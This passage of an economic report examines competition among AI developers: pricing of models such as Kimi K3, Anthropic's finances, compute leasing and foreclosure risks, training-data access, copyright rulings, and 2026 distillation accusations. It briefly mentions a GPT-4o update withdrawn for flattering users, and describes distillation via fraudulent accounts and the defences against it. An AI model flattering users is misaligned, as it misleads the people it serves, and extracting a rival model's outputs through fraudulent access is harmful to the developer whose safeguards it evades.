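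Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far a follower can get and what it still lacks. Moonshot introduced the model on 16 July 2026, and it came third on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares what it cost to run the whole index on each model:

| Model | Cost of running the index | Output speed (tokens per second) |
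|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 was cheaper than the two models ahead of it, but it was slow and cost more than three times as much to run as some slightly weaker models. Taboga concludes that Moonshot entered the market as another supplier at frontier prices. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, was far cheaper than comparable models in January 2025.

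Investors seem to have drawn the same distinction. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% after R1, which suggested that AI might need fewer chips, but by only 4.6% around the release of Kimi K3 in July. The shares that fell most in July were those of two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell by 1.8% and 5%. The release coincided with company earnings reports and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so it was not the only cause. But the pattern fits Taboga's view that a new open model hurts other model sellers most when they have few other strengths.

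Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. It had covered the cost of building a near-frontier model but lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted it. Anthropic soon released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher.

Use of closed models has grown despite competition from open ones. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Over the same period, their weekly volume rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because OpenRouter's total grew more than a hundredfold.

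### Anthropic's accounts as a test

If fixed costs dominate, a developer's revenue should grow faster than its costs as it gains customers. Anthropic's figures over a full year fit this well. Its revenue grew about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

The most recent quarter fits this pattern less well. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The rise in expenses included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, but its margin fell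 from 19% to 15%. These margins imply that, even without those two items, costs rose by over 90 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

The main reason was the price of compute. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token use. More sales therefore require more chips, and Anthropic had to rent many of them at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. The simple theory assumes that c stays low however much a company sells, but chips were too scarce for that in 2026. Price competition also contributed, as price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, slightly more than the whole operating loss.

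Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter, but it is a poor guide to the economics of models because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that accounting adjustments also made up $94 billion of a $104 billion loss in the first nine months of the year.

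The accounts also allow a rough check of the free-entry calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate, close to the $100 billion in the example. With sales of that size, the formula gives three firms if F is between about $7 billion and $12 billion a year. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, but some of that went on serving customers rather than development. Three firms is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how much Anthropic spends on development.

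The formula also assumes that firms leave when they cannot cover their costs. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, which would be about $13.6 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI can stay in the market because investors expect it to become much larger. Moonshot had annual revenue of only about $300 million in June 2026, yet it was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion. As long as investors fund such losses, the market can have more developers than current sales would support.

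## Who owns the computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of the money they raise on renting computing power, and several of the companies they rent it from sell competing models. This matters for competition because the owners decide who gets new capacity and at what price.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

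Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
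| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute had been sold by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share rises to half, though a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The five therefore probably used less than half of the running compute.

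The rest of the world's AI compute probably runs open-weight models, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

### From sales, electricity and spending to chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns computing power by working out from chip makers' revenue how many chips they delivered, then using company disclosures and analysts' reports to divide them among the buyers. To add up different chips, it compares their advertised top speeds, although real performance depends on the task. A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

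Developers' use of chips is harder to estimate because they rarely say which chips they have. OpenAI has published its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore power 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

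A company's computing power can also be estimated from its spending. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was paying about $3.58 billion a year for cloud compute. At an estimated $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would pay for 209,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the figure based on power.

The other estimates are based on weaker evidence. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. It implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Google's chips the laboratory gets, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%.

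### Owner, tenant and builder

Google has the cheapest compute of the leading developers. It designs its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI's documentation suggests that it may pay less than half of what others pay to rent Nvidia chips. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini for companies and rents chips to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google uses part of the other half for search and advertising. As a result, Google DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

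OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power. Renting let them grow quickly without first paying for data centres, but they have to cover the owners' profits and order capacity years before they know how much they will need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that too little capacity sends customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay. Anthropic therefore planned for growth near the bottom of its expected range.

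xAI built its own supply. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Its two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A builder doesn't depend on a landlord, but it has to pay for its chips even when its own models can't earn enough from them. In May 2026 xAI's new parent solved that problem by renting one of the data centres to Anthropic.

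### Anthropic rents Colossus 1

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, Amodei said, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use Claude. On 6 May it announced that it would rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which had over 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI kept running its own models on Colossus 2, but the agreement soon grew to include part of that data centre too.

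Anthropic's rent was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quoted. That is about $5.30 an hour for each of the roughly 325,000 chips covered by June. In August 2025, customers with long contracts paid $3.96 an hour for a GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid at least the going rate for the newest chips, even though many of the chips it rented were older.

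Anthropic also got little security for its money, because either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called it a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

The companies have since expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared both companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The rent should reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, when Anthropic expects the last of the capacity to arrive. Neither side can give notice to end one agreement before January 2027, or the other before March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose the first part of this capacity as early as April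 2027.

SpaceX depends on the arrangement too. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Yet SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts. But the statement was plausible, given how scarce chips were.

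Under the deal, Anthropic's rent helps pay for the development of Grok, while SpaceX's chips help Anthropic keep customers whom Grok might otherwise win. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that Musk has publicly criticised Claude. The rivalry apparently did not deter either company from making the deal.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the supply

Taking over a rival's data centre could increase Anthropic's computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

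Suppose the two companies start with 20% and keep growing at those rates. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is 20% × (4/3)^t. It reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. It doubles in about two and a half years and would pass 100% during the sixth year.

The two companies' share of computing power cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow within a few years. It will probably slow well before that limit, because other buyers have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta want more for their own laboratories.

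After that, the leaders' compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even though the same chip performance keeps getting cheaper. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

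Slower growth in computing power would not stop progress, because developers could still find better training methods, but it could make their rivalry harsher. Today Anthropic can expand without taking capacity from OpenAI. If the two used most of the world's chips, each could grow quickly only by outbidding the other, and the chips' owners could charge both more.

### How a landlord could squeeze a tenant

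Economists call it foreclosure when a company shuts rivals out of an input or sales channel they need. A cloud company with its own models could refuse to renew a rival's contract, deliver capacity late or keep the newest chips for itself. It could also charge the rival so much for computing power that the rival had to raise its own prices.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also warns that they could learn about its plans from its orders and use that knowledge to compete with it.

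Whether a company that rents chips to a rival AI developer would gain by cutting it off depends on how easily the company can replace the rent. Suppose the company makes a profit of $4 billion a year from renting to the developer, which uses the chips to earn $20 billion from its own customers. If the company cuts the developer off, a fifth of those sales move to the company's own model. At a profit margin of 50%, they bring in $2 billion of profit, which is less than the $4 billion lost from renting, so the company does better to keep the developer as a customer. If chips are so scarce that the company can rent them out again immediately at the same price, it keeps the $4 billion and gains the $2 billion as well. The risk of losing rent is therefore a good deterrent to cutting off rivals when chips are plentiful, but a poor one in a shortage like that of 2026.

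The incentive to cut off a developer's computing power also varies between cloud providers. Google has a model that many Claude customers would accept as a substitute. Amazon's and Microsoft's own models are much less advanced, so they would win fewer of those customers, and Oracle and CoreWeave have no competing frontier model. A provider that owns shares in the developer has a further reason not to cut it off, since doing so would reduce the value of those shares.

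Tenants protect themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft but has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. In November 2026 it also agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years from a smaller company, TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Using several suppliers gives a tenant bargaining power only if some of them have spare capacity.

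Long contracts help a developer even in a shortage because they oblige the supplier to deliver, but they also oblige the developer to pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. It pays only as the capacity arrives, and it can leave if a supplier fails to fix a serious breach. These terms protect Anthropic much better than its SpaceX contract, which can be ended with 90 days' notice, but they tie it for years to three companies that compete with it.

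Anthropic is trying to depend less on companies such as Google and Amazon. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing equipment in data centres that partners build and manage for it, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Google and Amazon are still among the companies that may help finance its infrastructure, Google with up to $20 billion and Amazon with up to $15 billion.

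So far in 2026, owners of computing power have mostly rented more of it to their rivals. Amazon and Google both expanded their agreements with Anthropic in April, and SpaceX more than doubled the size of its agreement with Anthropic between June and October.

### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the most detailed official study of these partnerships in January 2025. Its staff had used their legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, which totaled more than $20 billion. In return, the cloud companies received shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

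The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and expensive for the developers in the partnerships to change cloud provider. The cloud companies could also obtain confidential technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

British regulators considered the narrower question of whether the partnerships counted as mergers. The Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic under merger law. In March 2025 it reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. These decisions did not settle whether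 a cloud company could harm a rival by withholding chips, since a supplier can do that without owning any shares.

The US Department of Justice at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic in its case against Google's search monopoly. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would help OpenAI and Microsoft, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand. A forced sale would have reduced Google's influence, but a smaller developer would also have lost one of its main backers.

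In July 2025 a British inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services and recommended a further investigation that could lead to special rules for them. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the two companies' cloud businesses should face the stricter duties of the EU's Digital Markets Act.

Since the FTC's report, Microsoft has lost much of its hold over OpenAI's supply of compute. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But investments in customers that then buy from the investor have grown far beyond the $20 billion the FTC examined.

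### Commitments and circular financing

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in future purchase and lease obligations in November 2026, most of them for computing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half the total before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs to keep growing to cover these obligations and its other costs. A company that needs such growth finds it harder to hold back a model that customers are waiting for.

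OpenAI publishes no comparable filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts known cloud and chip contracts, excluding data-centre leases, at $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. These totals include some optional spending. About $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts are non-cancellable, but it is unclear from the public documents whether OpenAI could cancel most of its own.

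Forecasts of OpenAI's compute spending vary. In February 2026, the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026–2030, though the two figures may not cover the same things. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports that the investment firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and expects them to cost $614 billion by 2030. Construction delays could lower that total.

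Some of the money for these purchases comes from the sellers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, and agreements to use both companies' technology. In April, Amazon promised Anthropic $5 billion and up to $20 billion more later. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

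Critics call this circular financing. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker can report $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for AI. Those sales can raise its share price and make the next investment easier. Both companies gain if the developer later earns enough from its users, but if the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a large customer.

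The Amazon deal is only partly circular, because Amazon's investments, including the earlier $8 billion, would cover at most a third of what Anthropic promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Suppliers also have a sound reason to invest, since a developer with secure funding is more likely to pay its bills.

The larger danger is that many companies now depend on the same two customers. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion in contracts for Oracle, all of them with OpenAI. To build the data centres, Oracle has sold shares and bonds and arranged credit from its equipment suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about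 80% more than an earlier forecast. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe its lenders.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a similar arrangement, in which a company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, so it could face a large loss if Anthropic stopped paying.

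Bernstein thinks the biggest cloud companies face little immediate danger. It worries more about specialised suppliers that borrow at high cost and need to keep their chips rented after the shortage ends. The Information has reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, so the shortage may already be easing. Cheaper compute would give Anthropic and OpenAI more bargaining power with their compute suppliers, but would also leave them paying above the market price under contracts they signed when chips were scarce.

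## Access to training data

A developer that has rented enough chips also needs training data. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the public web, while later training takes smaller amounts of more specialised data. A newcomer can get some of this data for free and buy much of the rest, but a few kinds belong to companies that have no reason to share them.

### Public web text

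Developers collect web text with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages and save copies. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to request that crawlers stay away, but crawlers can ignore it, so many owners also block them with software. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, as did about half of news sites across ten advanced countries. In July 2025 the network company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

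*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, robots.txt files had restricted about 5% of its text, but over 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources.

Early developers copied web pages before these restrictions, but this gave them only a modest advantage. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away, so a newcomer can still download much of the older web. Recent text is harder to get, but the leaders face the same restrictions. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 a year later, so late entrants could still find plenty of text.

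Developers can also generate training text with their own models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as substituting computing power for data, and cite an estimate that about 70% of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. A shortage of text is therefore less of a problem for a developer with plenty of chips.

### Licences and copyright

Some owners of large archives now charge AI developers for access. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year.

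A developer that bought all three licences at those prices would pay about $135 million a year. That is roughly 0.3% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure, but almost half of Moonshot's annual revenue in June 2026. By contrast, Reddit did not charge for bulk access when OpenAI used links shared there to choose the web pages for some of its early training data.

These licences raise the cost of entry but don't keep new developers out, because the owners can sell the same text many times. Reddit, for instance, also sells to OpenAI. An exclusive licence would harm competition more, since rivals could not buy the data at all. The OECD lists exclusive data partnerships among the main risks to competition.

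Copyright law could make data much more expensive. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. That September Anthropic settled with the writers who had sued for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

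A newcomer that follows Alsup's ruling can do this far more cheaply. Buying and scanning 480,000 books would cost about $10 million if each one cost $20. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

A newcomer cannot count on that price, because the law is not settled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided a similar case in Meta's favour. But he wrote that such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

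Early developers also gained from the delay between using the books and paying for them. Anthropic used the books when it had little revenue and settled once its revenue was large. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or five years of Moonshot's revenue.

### Google's two roles

Google also uses its search crawler to gather text for training its AI models. A publisher can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep its pages out of Gemini's training and still appear in search results. The setting does not cover AI features within search, such as AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks the crawler to avoid those features loses its place in search results, and few publishers can do without that. Google can therefore use pages that publishers withhold from OpenAI and Anthropic.

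Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in court in May 2025 that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of Gemini's training. According to Bloomberg, a document in the case showed that removing such pages had cut one dataset from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos on unfair terms. YouTube's rules bar other developers from training on its videos, while Google can train on them. Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found a breach, and EU law sets no deadline for a decision. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without removing them from search.

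In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some data on user behaviour with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. He refused to order a broader opt-out for publishers. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The index data would help a rival find pages, but the rival would still need the publishers' permission to crawl them.

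### Conversations with users

A developer can also learn where its model does badly from users' requests, corrections and preferences. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could favour whichever developer gets users first. The developer trains on what users provide, the improved model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. A company whose assistant comes preinstalled on phones could start the loop without having the best model.

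The loop matters most for unusual requests. Suppose one developer sees a billion conversations a month and its rival sees ten million. If a request comes up once in every thousand conversations, the larger developer sees it a million times and the rival sees it 10,000 times, enough for both to measure an answer's approval rate to within about one percentage point. If it comes up once in a million, the larger developer sees it 1,000 times and can measure the rate to within about three points, while the rival sees it ten times and has a margin of error of about 30 points.

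More data does not always keep rivals out. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that the advantage is strongest under these conditions:

- The data adds a lot to what the product is worth without it.
- Extra data stays useful even when the company already has a great deal.
- The data does not go out of date quickly.
- Rivals cannot buy similar data or copy the improvements.
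- Data from one user improves the product for others, and does so quickly.

Language models only partly meet these conditions. Rivals cannot buy ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can reproduce much of a model's knowledge by training on its answers. Most of a model's ability also comes from pretraining and from training on tasks that can be checked automatically, neither of which requires user data.

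There is little sign so far that the loop has excluded any developer. ChatGPT has had by far the most users since 2022, yet Anthropic and Google have both released models that surpassed OpenAI's best. Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default until autumn 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it use their chats, so it evidently expected some benefit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business customers' data by default, so the companies that spend most on Claude and GPT models contribute less to the loop than their spending suggests.

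User feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The best evidence for the loop comes from Cursor, a narrower product that suggests the next edit to a piece of code and records whether the programmer accepts it. In 2025 the company used this feedback to train a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The feedback is clear and arrives within seconds. Comparable feedback is harder to get on a chatbot's legal advice, because the user may never find out whether the advice was right.

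### Expert work and practice environments

Developers pay people to produce training data for skills that models don't learn well from web text. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write good answers, compare a model's answers or list what a correct answer must contain.

Developers also buy practice environments, which combine a task, some tools and an automatic check. In a programming environment, the model receives a faulty program, edits it and runs commands. The environment then runs tests and gives a reward if the program passes. Over many attempts, training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to a reward.

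The main obstacle for a newcomer is cost. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, over seven times the price of the three licences above. Most suppliers work for several developers, but that can change when a customer buys a stake. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers. Google and OpenAI moved work elsewhere, which shows that depending on a rival's supplier is risky and that a large customer can easily replace a supplier.

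Followers can also build environments with software. To train Kimi K2 to use tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model in about 1,800 environments with 85,000 tasks. This approach works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The need for expert judgement is probably a more lasting barrier in law and medicine, where few tasks can be checked automatically.

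### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that is behind can send requests to a leading developer's model, keep the good answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The leader may have needed costly training environments and thousands of attempts to teach its model to solve a type of problem, while the follower starts from finished solutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

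When DeepSeek introduced R1 in 2025, it tested how much distillation helps by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after practicing on problems with automatically checked answers. It solved 72.6% after training on answers from R1.

The written reasoning of the leader's models is especially valuable training data. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

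The benefits of distillation vary by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can greatly improve a model in an area where its developer has not yet set up its own training, but that most distillation is routine processing of existing data. Distillation is also much more useful for catching up with a leading developer than for overtaking it, since the follower mainly learns what the leader can already do.

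### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five of them. The periods differ, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals:

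| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

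The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

The dates in the agencies' claim about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek could have used the two American models only to train later models.

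"Core" also seems too strong if it refers to the whole of training. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion it used to pretrain Qwen3. Distilled data could still have mattered a great deal in later training; DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in its 2025 experiment.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and the company would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

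China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. The point about the technique is fair, and American developers have themselves trained on authors' work without permission, but this does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

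At least one Chinese company seems to have chosen differently. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

American developers have responded by restricting access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new limits on access to Claude's reasoning cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company also said it introduced the limits for safety, because distilled models can have dangerous biological or cyber capabilities without matching safeguards. How much the loss of data slows Chinese developers won't be clear until they release new models.

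The limits have drawbacks for Anthropic and its ordinary customers. Some developers had to change their software, and the limits wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic also gave up payment for trillions of tokens, according to 许. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, ten trillion tokens would have brought in $100 million, less than 1% of its third-quarter revenue. A smaller developer would find such customers harder to turn away. Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model.

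## How models reach customers

A developer can sell its model through its own app, but many people first use AI in a product they already have, such as a search engine, a phone or an office program. The companies that own those products decide which models appear in them, and several also make their own models.

### The channels and their owners

| Channel | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
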